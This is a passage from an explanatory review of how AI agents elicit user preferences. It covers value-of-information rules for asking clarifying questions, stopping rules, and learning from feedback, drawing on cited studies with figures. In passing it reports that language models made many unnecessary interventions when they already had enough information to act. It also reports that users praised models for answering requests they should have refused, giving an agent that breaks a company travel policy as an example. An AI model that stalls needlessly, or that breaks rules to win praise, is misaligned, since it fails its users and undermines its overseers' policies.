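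Its user model consists mainly of 200 imaginary investors, who each give different weights to dimensions such as risk, income and fees. A portfolio's score on each dimension combines several of its measured features. For example, a portfolio scores higher on the risk dimension if it has a lower risk level, is less volatile and holds more in bonds. Its utility for an imaginary investor is the average of its scores, weighted by how much that investor values each dimension.

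Since each imaginary investor ranks all the portfolios, GUIDE can measure its uncertainty about the ranking instead of about the weights:

EIG(q) = H(ranking) − Σ P(y | q) × H(ranking | y)

A question that would refine the weights without changing the order of any portfolios has zero value. This suits an agent that must act, though the agent could still ask a question to settle the order of two portfolios it would never recommend.

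GUIDE can ask the user to choose between two portfolios, say which of two dimensions matters more, or confirm a rule such as "nothing above 40% risk". It can also propose a dimension that the model doesn't yet contain. In each case, it calculates how likely each imaginary investor would have been to give the user's answer and adjusts the investors' weights accordingly, so every answer updates the same posterior. A soft rule counts against portfolios that break it, while a hard rule excludes them. If the user's later choices keep breaking a hard rule, GUIDE makes it soft.

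Free text updates the same posterior. When an investor writes "I love volatility", a language model scores how strongly the sentence counts for or against each dimension, and GUIDE uses the scores to adjust the imaginary investors' weights. A cap limits how far one remark can move the posterior. If the text mentions something that no dimension covers, the language model can suggest a new dimension. GUIDE adds it only if it corresponds to measured features of the portfolios and isn't redundant.

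The priors come from the 2024 Investor Survey of the National Financial Capability Study, which covers American investors. A program searches the survey for groups that differ from the average by at least ten points on a 100-point scale. For example, if investors aged 55 and over scored 12 points lower on planning horizon, and 80% of them were below the population average, GUIDE would store this pattern as a rule with a confidence of 0.8. A developer sees each rule as an English sentence and can edit or reject it before it affects any user. This review makes the demographic assumptions visible, but the rule would still stereotype the 20% of older investors who don't fit it.

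Tiwari and colleagues found that ranking such different questions by expected information gain alone favors some types that rarely produce the large gains expected of them. GUIDE therefore multiplies each question's expected gain by a weight for its type. The weight starts at 1, falls to 0.5 if a question of that type doesn't measurably reduce uncertainty, and falls to 0.25 after a second failure. This would penalize some questions that are less informative than expected, but not those that overload the user, because even a random answer can narrow the posterior, and GUIDE would count that as a success.

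The likelihood also doesn't account for how complex a question is. For a choice between two portfolios, GUIDE uses OPEN's formula with the difference in utility doubled. If one portfolio's utility is higher by 0.2, the formula gives the user about a 60% chance of choosing it. This leaves plenty of room for mistakes, but the same amount for a simple pair as for one that takes a minute to read.

### How GUIDE performed with simulated investors

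For the evaluation, a language model generated 75 portfolios from information published by Fidelity and Vanguard. Claude Sonnet 5 simulated five investors: an aggressive young one, a balanced one in mid-career, a conservative retiree, one interested in sustainability and one who wanted global diversification. Each investor had hidden weights that determined their best portfolio. Every method ran 50 conversations of 15 turns with each investor and recommended a portfolio after every turn.

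Tiwari and colleagues measured regret, the utility of the best available portfolio minus the utility of the recommended one. The table gives the average regret over all conversations. It includes a version of GUIDE that, after settling on the dimensions, could only ask the investor to compare portfolios.

| Turn | OPEN | PEBOL | GUIDE, comparisons only | GUIDE, all question types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
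| 1 | 0.678 | 0.651 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0.499 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.461 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 0.519 | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.392 | 0.026 | 0.071 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.348 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

GUIDE's recommendations after one turn were better than those of OPEN and PEBOL after 15. By turn 5, its regret was more than 90% lower than theirs. Its advantage was less clear over GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.7, which ran the conversation without a Bayesian model. GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner than they did for the young investor and the retiree, but was only competitive with them for the other three.

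Tiwari and colleagues attribute the low initial regret to the survey priors and the opening phase, in which GUIDE identifies the dimensions that matter to the investor. Their own comparisons provide little evidence that the priors help. Regret at turn 1 was 0.442 with neither, 0.444 with the priors alone, and 0.279 with both. They didn't test the opening phase without the priors, so the improvement may come from that phase alone or from combining the two.

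The full version's regret more than doubled between turn 5 and turn 15, while the regret of the version limited to comparisons fell until turn 8 and then stayed low. By the end, even the version with only comparisons, no priors and no opening phase had a regret of 0.077, slightly lower than the full version's. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that, late in a conversation, a type of question that GUIDE hasn't used for a while can look informative but disturb a posterior that already fits well. They add that GUIDE would normally stop before this happened, and continued only so that every method had 15 turns.

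The gain from varying the question types was also smaller than the loss from the rebound. The full version was ahead of the comparisons-only version by 0.004 at turn 5 but behind it by 0.054 at turn 15. For an agent that can ask at most three questions, the additional types are a small benefit. A developer who expects longer conversations might prefer to find the right dimensions first and then ask only for comparisons.

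The evaluation used only simulated investors, whereas Handa and colleagues had tested OPEN on people. The set-up also suited GUIDE in some respects. The simulated investors' utilities were weighted sums of portfolio features, which is close to what GUIDE assumes. OPEN had to describe the portfolios with ten features that were either present or absent, although portfolios differ mainly by degree. The large gap between the two systems may therefore be smaller with other products and real customers.

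Most importantly, the simulation could not measure overload, because it used Claude Sonnet 5 in place of people, who can get bored comparing portfolios. A person's answers would probably be less reliable at turn 12 than at turn 2, but GUIDE would still weight them equally, so the rebound might begin earlier with real investors.

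## Deciding whether to ask and when to stop

GUIDE's test conversations ran for 15 turns, but a person booking a flight would want the agent to stop asking questions much sooner. Expected information gain can't determine when to stop, because it measures only how much the agent would learn from an answer, not how bad a wrong booking would be for the user or how much the question would bother her.

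Since the 1960s, decision theorists have used a measure that takes the cost of mistakes into account, called the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to AI agents that have to choose between asking and acting. The net value of a question is

expected loss if the agent acts now − expected loss if it acts after the answer − burden on the user.

The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a net value above zero.

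### What one question is worth

Suppose an agent is 60% sure which of two flights its user prefers, and booking the wrong one would cost her $40. If it books now, its expected loss is 0.4 × $40 = $16. If it first asks a question that users answer correctly 90% of the time, then books the flight the answer indicates, its expected loss is 0.1 × $40 = $4. The question reduces the expected loss by $12, so it is worth asking if the burden on the user is less than $12. If users answered correctly only 70% of the time, the expected loss after asking would be $12, so the question would be worth asking only if the burden were less than $4.

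If the agent is already 95% sure, even the better question is worth nothing, because an answer in favour of the other flight would lower the agent's confidence only to 68% and it would still make the same booking.

| Agent's confidence before asking | Expected loss without a question | Value if 70% of answers are correct | Value if 90% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 | $8 | $16 |
| 60% | $16 | $4 | $12 |
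| 80% | $8 | $0 | $4 |
| 95% | $2 | $0 | $0 |

When there are two options and both mistakes are equally bad, the value of asking one question is the loss from a mistake multiplied by the difference between the accuracy of the user's answer and the agent's confidence in its guess. A single question therefore helps only if the user's answer is more reliable than the agent's guess.

The table also shows that information gain can mislead. The less reliable question yields about 0.12 bits when the agent is at 50%, and the more reliable question yields about the same when the agent is at 95%, but the first is worth $8 and the second is worth nothing.

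*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds on a well-known result that, apart from the burden of answering, a question can't make the expected decision worse. But that expectation uses the agent's own probabilities, so the result may not hold if the agent misjudges how often users make mistakes. Suppose an agent is choosing between two options, is 80% sure of one, and loses $40 if it chooses wrongly. It assumes that 90% of users' answers are correct, but only 70% are. It will follow an answer that contradicts its guess, so asking raises its expected loss from $8 to $12. A confusing question can therefore do harm even if it takes the user no effort to answer.

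### When silence favours majority tastes

If the agent doesn't ask, it has to guess, and its best guess is usually what most people want. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, studied who gains and who loses from this. In their model, each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes. On a city trip, for example, one group might want museums and historical sites, and the other restaurants and cafés. Each user departs from her group's taste on any one preference with probability p. The system asks about k preferences and guesses the rest. If it gets B of them wrong, the user's utility is

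U = n − k − B,

so one question costs her as much as one wrong guess.

With ten preferences, two equal groups and p = 0.1, a system that asks no questions gets half of the preferences right, for an average utility of 5. One question usually reveals the user's group and raises the average to about 7.4. A second lowers it to 6.6 because asking loses more utility than the answer gains. If p is 0.4, knowing the user's group barely helps predict their other preferences, and even one question lowers the average to 4.7.

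Now suppose that 90% of users belong to one group, with p = 0.1 again. Asking nothing gives an average utility of 8.2, compared with 7.4 for asking one question, so a system that maximises the average asks nothing. It gets about nine of the ten preferences right for users in the larger group, but only about one for those in the smaller group. Park and colleagues conclude that maximising the average systematically underserves people with minority tastes. A company that judged its agent by average satisfaction might not notice this problem.

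They therefore also consider measures of welfare that give more weight to users who are badly served. They tested these on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked and subtracting 0.3 of a correct guess for each question. Average utility was highest with four questions. As badly served users were given more weight, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten. With ten questions, everyone has the same utility, 7, which is lower than the best average.

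More concern for the worst-off doesn't always justify more questions, though. When answering a question lowers a user's utility as much as a wrong guess does, asking about everything leaves every user with a utility of zero. In that version of the model, the best number of questions can rise and then fall back to zero as aversion to inequality grows. The system can also hedge by including something for both groups. This works for a city itinerary, which can include both museums and cafés, but not for a flight booking, where the agent has to choose one flight.

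The model assumes that users always answer correctly and find every question equally burdensome. If people with unusual tastes find the questions hardest, asking more may help them less than the model implies. An agent could reduce this problem by letting users volunteer what is unusual about their trip, so most people don't have to answer questions meant for a few.

### Whether language models know when to ask

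A missing preference may not affect the decision. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by checking whether one action is acceptable under every preference the user might have. If so, the agent should take that action. If not, it should ask, unless no action meets the user's requirements. In that case, it should propose changing one of the requirements, because more information about preferences won't help.

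In one of their examples, four residents each rank four apartments, and the agent has to choose the apartment whose lowest ranking is highest. With complete rankings, that is Apartment 1, which nobody ranks below third. If the agent doesn't know whether one resident prefers Apartment 1 or Apartment 3, it can still choose Apartment 1, which is best either way. But if it doesn't know whether the same resident prefers Apartment 1 or Apartment 2, it has to ask, because the answer determines which of them to rent.

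The researchers gave four language models 4,320 tasks about apartments, meetings, allocating objects, and matching. The tasks came in pairs that shared the same kind of gap or constraint, but only one task in each pair required the model to ask or propose a change.

| Model | Correct decisions, all tasks | Correct decisions, missing preferences | Both tasks in a pair correct, missing preferences |
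|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 95.5% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.3% | 90.3% | 81.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.5% | 88.5% | 79.4% |

Most errors were unnecessary interventions, which included questions about preferences, questions about the group's decision rule, and changes to requirements. GPT-6 Astra made 303 of its 321 errors, and Claude Sonnet 5 made 468 of its 551, on tasks where the model already had enough information to act. GPT-6 Astra failed to act on about 14% of the tasks where it should have, but made a wrong decision on fewer than 1% of the tasks where it needed to intervene.

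On half of the tasks, the instructions also specified exactly what an answer had to contain and asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. This raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 92.6% to 97.6% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 85.7% to 94.2%. In a separate comparison, a reminder about when to intervene helped only slightly once the instructions were explicit. So before the agent asks anything, a developer should probably have it write down what it would book after each possible answer.

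These were puzzles with exact solutions, and the test doesn't account for probabilities or the burden of asking. An agent that was 95% sure of its user's preferred flight would still have to ask, because the less likely preference calls for a different booking. With a net-value calculation, it could book without asking. Under either approach, the agent shouldn't ask when the same booking is best for every possible preference.

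### How many questions people tolerate

To apply the net-value formula, a developer needs an estimate of the burden. The most detailed measurements here come from Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*. They showed paid participants a product from Amazon's catalogue, then hid it and had a program ask questions to find it. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure", and could stop at any time. After each answer, they saw the program's 16 best guesses.

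For 53 participants, the program used the correct answer to each question, whatever the person had said. For another 48, it used their actual answers, including mistakes.

| | Program used correct answers | Program used people's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions per product | 11.4 | 21 |
| Median | 7 | 14 |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
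| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
| Would use such a system again | 61% | 40% |

Mistakes misled the program, which then needed more questions and seemed less relevant. People may therefore tire partly because they see no progress. But the experiment didn't randomly assign conversation lengths, so it can't separate that from the effect of answering more questions. It also doesn't estimate how many people would give up at a given question, such as the fourth.

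About half of the people in the first group said they were willing to answer six to ten questions. *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020) describes a similar experiment in which 21 paid participants gave an average of 15 answers per item, and 71% said they would answer 10 to 20 questions. An agent's customers are likely to be less patient than paid participants.

In Zou and colleagues' experiment, careless answers showed no clear trend as conversations went on. Overall, 17% of answers were wrong in the first group and 12% in the second. This fits the finding that tiredness affected Canadian students' choices between gambles much less than difficulty did. But people who grew tired could leave, and the researchers had excluded anyone who seemed to answer at random, so a longer compulsory questionnaire might produce more errors.

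The wording of a question mattered more. Almost all the answers to a few questions were wrong, probably because those questions were ambiguous. In the experiment with 21 people, only 1.5% of answers were wrong, so a developer can't assume that a similar product's error rate will apply to their own.

Whether questions help or annoy people also depends on how relevant they are and whether people can skip them. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of research on conversational search, reports that web users are more likely to engage with specific clarifying questions, and that they can ignore a question and go straight to the results. Microsoft's design guidance recommends keeping sessions short, making them optional where possible, and using them sparingly because they distract people from what they came to do.

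In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered questions accepted 76% of the correct recommendations unchanged, compared with 61% in the other group. But as described earlier, their acceptance of faulty recommendations was also 13 points higher. If a booking has a 10% chance of containing some other $40 mistake, that increase adds about 50 cents to the expected loss, which is small for a question worth $12 but about half the value of a question worth $1.

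The time it takes to answer a question is a minor burden. People in the product-search experiment took about seven seconds per answer, which is worth about 4 cents at $20 an hour. The risk that the user gives up is probably more important. If an extra question makes one user in 50 abandon a booking worth $40 to them, the question costs users an average of 80 cents each. A company could measure how often an extra question makes its own users give up by showing randomly chosen users one question more or fewer.

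An agent can sometimes spare the user a question by looking for the answer in their calendar or old emails. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model the choice between searching and asking for several agents that share one person's attention. Suppose the user's records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and a search finds it 80% of the time when it is there. The first search then has a 40% chance of success. If it fails, a second has only a 13% chance, and asking probably becomes the better choice.

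Wang and colleagues count the cost of interrupting the user separately from the cost of her answer. An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking early, because she can reply while it continues. It can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. In 864 simulated cases, their method reduced total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

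### Comparing stopping rules

The simplest stopping rule is to ask every user a fixed number of questions, such as two. This is predictable, but it asks too many questions of a user whose preference is already clear and perhaps too few of one with unusual needs. Another approach is to stop when uncertainty has fallen far enough, or when recent answers have barely reduced it. But answers can fail to reduce uncertainty because the questions were poor. An agent booking a flight may learn nothing from three confusing questions about gambles, even though one about layovers would be enough to choose the flight. Uncertainty may also keep falling because the agent is learning about seat and meal preferences that won't affect which flight it books.

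Dong and colleagues compared several rules on a flight-choice task. The agent saw five earlier choices by a simulated user and had to pick the best of three new flights. The table shows results with GPT-4.1. A higher score means the chosen flight suited the user better, and the last column subtracts 0.05 for each question asked.

| Rule | Average number of questions | Score | Score after the charge |
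|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Ask two questions | 2 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Ask four questions | 4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Ask until 90% confident | 2.8 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Ask while net value is positive, assuming a cost of 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Ask while net value is positive, assuming a cost of 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

When it assumed a penalty of 0.01 per question, the net-value rule scored the same as asking four fixed questions while asking only one or two. But at the higher penalty, the version that assumed the true penalty scored slightly worse than the version that assumed too low a penalty, so it must have stopped too early. In a guessing task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rule instead kept asking when the penalty was very high, and scored −0.96 when never asking would have scored 0. The rule depends on a language model's estimates of its own uncertainty, which Dong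 and colleagues found less accurate for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals.

REVOIR, a system by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, also asks only when the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking. In one test, the assistant had to work out what users meant by ambiguous factual questions. The researchers compared REVOIR with two other rules. One stopped asking once uncertainty had fallen by a set share, and the other ranked questions by information gain. With GPT-5.4 mini, both gave answers about as accurate as REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a second test, with simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's hidden preferences, while a model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Both tests used simulated users, so they didn't measure how much the questions would annoy real people.

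Most of these methods look only one question ahead, which can make them stop too soon. The agent in the earlier example was 95% sure which flight the user preferred, faced a $40 loss if it booked the wrong one, and could ask questions that users answer correctly 90% of the time. One question is worth nothing to it because no single answer would change the booking. But two answers in favour of the other flight, if their errors were independent, would make that flight 81% likely to be the right one. If the agent asks a second question only when the first answer favours the other flight, the expected loss falls from $2.00 to $0.76, with an average of 1.14 questions. This plan is worthwhile if each question costs the user less than about $1.09. Similarly, in the sushi data, one or two questions weren't worth asking, but three were.

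A sensible procedure for a booking agent is to list what it would book after each possible answer, allowing for a short follow-up question where one answer would be surprising. If the booking would be the same for every answer, the agent should stop asking. Otherwise, it should ask the question when the expected saving exceeds the burden of answering. A limit of a few questions is still useful because both estimates may be wrong, and the user should be able to end the questions at any point.

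### When high stakes justify a question

High stakes increase the value of a question only if an answer could change the decision. If both mistakes cost $400 instead of $40, the agent that is 95% sure still gains nothing from a single answer that is correct 90% of the time. But a question that users answer correctly 99% of the time, perhaps because it shows both itineraries in full, would be worth $1.60 when a mistake costs $40 and $160 when it costs $4,000.

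The result changes when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that its user prefers the short layover, but booking the short one would cost her $400 if she actually needs the long one, for example to be sure of reaching a wedding. Booking the long layover unnecessarily would cost only $40. Without asking, the agent does best to book the short layover, with an expected loss of $20. If her answers are correct 90% of the time, an answer in favour of the long layover raises the probability that she needs it from 5% to 32%. That makes the long layover the better booking, although she still probably prefers the short one. The question reduces the expected loss to $5.80, so it is worth $14.20.

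Dong and colleagues use two guessing games, each with a penalty of 0.05 per question, to show how the stakes affect when their method stops asking. When it was guessing an animal and a correct guess was worth 1 point, it stopped after eight questions with the right answer, at 55% confidence. When it was guessing a medical diagnosis worth 10 points, it kept asking past 90% confidence and corrected a wrong diagnosis after 13 questions. These are single examples chosen to show the method at its best, but they illustrate why one confidence threshold doesn't suit every decision.

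A mistake also costs less if the user can reverse it. If she can change a wrong booking for $5, the question that was worth $12 in the original example is worth only $1.50, and the agent may do better to book and let her correct it. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed simulated users to correct answers, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections combined. The other methods in that test did not adapt this way. For a nonrefundable ticket or a large transfer, the agent should count the full loss.

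An agent should usually ask for confirmation before an expensive, irreversible action, even if it is sure of the user's preference. The value calculation covers only the mistakes the agent has considered, but the agent may also have misread the date or the passenger's name. A 2% chance of an undetected $3,000 error means an expected loss of $60. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had answered questions named the planted mistake in only 30% of the faulty recommendations, compared with 38% in the other group, a difference that may be due to chance. A confirmation screen that caught 30% of such errors would still save $18 on average. An agent could try to catch more by showing the date, price and cancellation terms beside the button instead of asking only "Shall I book it?"

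## Asking for feedback after the agent has acted

A confirmation screen is the agent's last chance to prevent a wrong booking, but feedback after the trip can improve later ones. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a few bookings the agent ask whether the layover was too long, too short or just right. This is easier to answer than a hypothetical question because the user only has to remember how the wait felt, rather than imagine one or weigh it against a probability.

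She won't remember everything the agent might want to know. People recall surprising and unpleasant events more easily than ordinary ones, and soon forget details such as the flights they turned down. The agent also can't tell from her answer how much too long the layover was, and it learns little about her attitude to risk. A traveller who found three hours too long may still refuse a 50-minute connection, so the agent would have to ask what chance of missing her flight she would have accepted for a shorter wait.

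An agent that books a trip should ask "Are you happy with this booking?" after the trip rather than at checkout, when the answer may reflect only how good the booking sounds. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people shop with the help of one of two chatbots. The researchers had trained the first on ratings that an AI judge gave straight after a conversation, and the second on ratings that the judge gave after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase. People who used the first chatbot rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average when they had just decided. Once they learned whether the product met their requirements, the average fell to 2.65, and the regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product, was 64%. Ratings of the second chatbot hardly changed (3.69 and 3.71), and its regret rate was 23%.

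### Updating a layover estimate

Suppose the agent is learning the longest layover a traveller will tolerate, and considers limits of one to five hours equally likely. After a three-hour layover, the traveller says it was too long. The agent assumes she would say this with probability 0.9 if her limit is below three hours, 0.2 if it is exactly three, and 0.05 if it is above.

| Her limit | Probability before | Probability of "too long" | Product | Probability after |
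|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 2 hours | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 3 hours | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 4 hours | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 5 hours | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.42, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The average estimate falls from 3.0 hours to about 1.8.

Behind that average, limits of one hour and two hours are equally likely, and the next trip can help tell them apart. Suppose the agent books a 2-hour layover and applies the same error rates to the new answer. If she says "too long" again, the probability that her limit is one hour rises to 81%. If she doesn't, the probability that it is two hours rises to 66%, and the average goes back up to 2.3 hours. After the first answer, the agent still gives a 14% probability to limits of three hours or more, so it can correct its estimate if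 she pressed the wrong button or was only complaining about a noisy terminal.

### Keeping lessons about flights to flights

Clatterbuck and colleagues propose a scheme in which the user's self-rating puts her in one of five risk classes, and feedback then adjusts the agent's behaviour in one domain. If a cautious user keeps choosing slightly riskier flights, the agent books such flights for her but leaves her class unchanged. If her behaviour clearly contradicts her self-rating, the agent may match her with a different risk profile.

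They don't specify how much contradicting evidence this should take, but an agent could calculate it. Suppose it assigns an 80% chance that a user is cautious and a 20% chance that she is average. If cautious travellers pick the riskier of two itineraries 20% of the time and average travellers 50%, one risky choice lowers the probability that she is cautious to 62%. A second in a row lowers it to 39%, and a third to 20%. Waiting for the third seems sensible, because changing her class affects many later bookings. The agent should count only trips where a safer flight was available.

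By default, an agent should apply what it learns in one domain only to that domain. People's attitudes in different domains are related, with a correlation of about 0.5 between self-ratings, so if a user is one standard deviation bolder than average about travel, the best guess is that she is half a standard deviation bolder about money. But this leaves most of her attitude to money unexplained, and the agent would probably learn more from one direct question about her savings than from any number of trips. Feedback about layovers also partly reflects boredom, which isn't a factor in choosing a pension. An agent that can't ask might still shift its starting estimate for money part of the way toward her attitude to travel.

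Even a single domain can be too broad for one general preference. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) tested writing assistants that learned from a user's edits to their drafts. GPT-4 played the user, who wanted different styles for different types of document, such as bullet points for encyclopaedia articles and playful stories for news. When two assistants inferred one general preference, their summaries needed 20% to 35% more edits than those of an assistant that learned nothing. Their emails needed 14% to 21% less editing, perhaps because the user's preferences for different emails had more in common.

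The paper's own method, CIPHER, looks up the most similar earlier documents and applies only the preferences it inferred from those. Its best versions reduced editing by nearly a third on summaries and almost three-quarters on emails. A travel-booking agent could likewise apply only the preferences it inferred from similar trips, since someone who enjoys a long layover on holiday may hate one on the way to a meeting.

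### When a bad risk turns out well

Suppose the agent books a 45-minute connection that travellers miss 30% of the time. If this traveller makes it, she is $60 better off than with a safer flight, because she arrives two hours earlier. If she misses it, she is $300 worse off. On average the booking costs her $48, since 0.7 × $60 − 0.3 × $300 = −$48.

She will catch her flight 70% of the time, though, and may well tell the agent that the layover was just right. Three such bookings in a row have a 34% chance of all turning out well. An agent that treats her praise as approval of the risk will keep making bookings that lose her $48 on average. Her feedback can just as easily make the agent too cautious. A connection that travellers miss only 5% of the time leaves her $42 better off on average, but if she happens to miss it, she may tell the agent never to book one like it again.

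People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, which psychologists call outcome bias. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described other people's medical decisions and gambles, and their outcomes, to students. The students knew they had all the relevant information that the decision maker had. Even so, when the outcome was good, they rated the thinking as better and the decision maker as more competent, and were more willing to let that person decide for them. This greater willingness matters most here, because users may trust a lucky agent with more than they should.

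*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first of these experiments with 692 people instead of the original 20, and found that people considered the outcome more important to their judgement when it was good. The size of the bias varies between studies. In *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases*, the average rating was 4.79 after good outcomes and 3.04 after bad ones. In *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making*, people who read about a doctor's decision in their native language rated it 5.54 out of 7 when it turned out well and 5.12 when it didn't. None of these people had missed a flight, so the experiments can't show how much a traveller's own bad luck would affect her.

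An agent can limit the effect of this bias by estimating the odds from airline records and using feedback only to learn about preferences. It can also state the odds when it asks: "You made your 45-minute connection, but about three in ten travellers miss it. Should I book one like it again?" *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* offers some support for this wording, reporting that earlier experiments had reduced the bias by drawing people's attention to the decision maker's intentions before they gave a rating.

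### Flights she never took and answers she never gave

An agent that always books 3-hour layovers can learn that three hours is acceptable, but not that the user would have preferred two. An overly cautious default may therefore persist for years, even if the user always reports being satisfied. The agent could ask about a real alternative, such as "There was also a flight with a 90-minute layover. Would you have preferred it?" This question is still partly hypothetical, but the times and prices are real. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an investing agent could similarly ask which of two trades the user thinks was better. They also warn against inferring too much from a choice alone, because the user may never have looked at the other options. When two flights seem about equally good, the agent can book the less familiar kind to learn whether the user likes it.

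Politeness may also distort feedback. People tend to give each other socially acceptable answers, but Clatterbuck and colleagues consider it unclear whether they do this with AI systems too. If they do, praise is weaker evidence that the user was satisfied. Suppose a layover is equally likely to have suited the user or not, and 90% of satisfied users say "just right". If 10% of dissatisfied users say the same, the probability that the layover suited a user who gives this answer is 90%. If 40% of dissatisfied users say it to be nice, the probability falls to 69%.

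Many users won't answer, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose 80% of travellers were satisfied, but only 10% of them reply, while 40% of the dissatisfied ones do. Half of the replies will then be complaints, although only 20% of travellers were dissatisfied. An agent that ignored the missing replies would change bookings that most people liked. In this example, silence is weak evidence of satisfaction, because it raises the probability that a traveller was satisfied from 80% to 86%.

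### Ratings, comparisons, edits and complaints

Feedback can take several forms, and the agent doesn't have to request all of them.

| Form | Flight example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | "Four stars" | Takes a second | Gives no reason, and luck affects it |
| Comparison | "I'd rather have had the 90-minute layover" | Covers an option the agent didn't book | The user has to imagine the other trip |
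| Edit | She replaces the proposed flight with another | Comes from a real decision | May fix only part of the problem |
| Complaint | "Five hours in Doha again!" | The agent doesn't have to ask | Praise is much rarer, and software often misses both |

Asking whether a layover was too long, too short or just right is more useful than asking for a star rating, because the agent learns which way to adjust the next one.

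People already give unprompted feedback to chatbots. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 300 conversations from a public collection and found feedback in about 30% of them. In the 101 cases of feedback, users repeated or rephrased a request 37 times, pointed out an error 31 times, asked for clarification 24 times and gave positive feedback only 9 times. They explained what was wrong in 18 of the 31 cases where they pointed out an error. Users have more reason to correct a chatbot than to thank it, since a correction may get them a better answer.

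Finding this feedback automatically is harder. A language model flagged 134 passages in the same conversations, but only 58 were correct, and it missed over 40% of the real cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that many of the false alarms were debatable and still contained a useful signal. They ran the method on a million conversations and trained three models on some of the responses that users had praised. A human judge, who didn't know which model wrote which response, preferred the trained versions in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons with the originals. But the originals were base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants.

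Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised models for answering requests the models should have refused. An employee might similarly thank a travel agent for breaking the company's travel policy. Liu and colleagues also used the content of complaints to write better responses and trained models on them. Compared with models trained on new responses written without the complaints, these models did better in most tests with short questions but worse in every test with longer, more complex ones. Correcting one traveller's layover limit is easier than training a model for everybody, but complaints can still be difficult for an agent to use because they may come days later and concern an earlier flight.

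Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that an edit gives three kinds of feedback at once: an example of what the user wants, a comparison showing that the user prefers the new version to the old one, and a score for the draft that gets worse the more the user has to change. These can lead to different conclusions. If a traveller replaces a 3-hour layover with a 2-hour one because it was next on the list, she prefers two hours to three, but her ideal may be 90 minutes. An agent that treated her edit as an example would stop at two hours, while one that treated it as a comparison would keep looking. Misra and colleagues trained separate models on the different kinds of feedback, then used a program that favoured whichever model's drafts needed the fewest edits. With simulated users, this worked better than relying on any one kind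 of feedback.

There is less evidence from people. Gao and colleagues asked three people to edit summaries to fit a given preference, and the three left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of summaries written by a model that knew the preference. CIPHER stores its inferences as short descriptions, such as "bullet points", which the user can read and correct. But it treats a draft that the user barely changed as a success, so if a busy user leaves a mediocre draft alone, CIPHER will learn to write more drafts like that.

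### When circumstances change

A traveller who was happy with long layovers may no longer want them after she takes a new job, has a child or injures her knee. An agent that is already confident about her preferences will not ask again, so it will probably detect the change only from her reaction to a bad booking.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated users of household robots and shopping assistants. The agents learned each user's preferences and then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences, let the agents learn again and gave them a second test. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

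| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Can ask before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Gets feedback after acting | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask beforehand did worse after the change than the agent with no memory. It treated its stored notes about each user as certain, so it no longer found anything to ask about. By the end, feedback after acting worked almost as well alone as it did combined with questions beforehand. The questions mainly prevented mistakes while the agent was still learning, which matters when each mistake wastes a ticket. But the simulated users corrected every mistake, and real users often won't.

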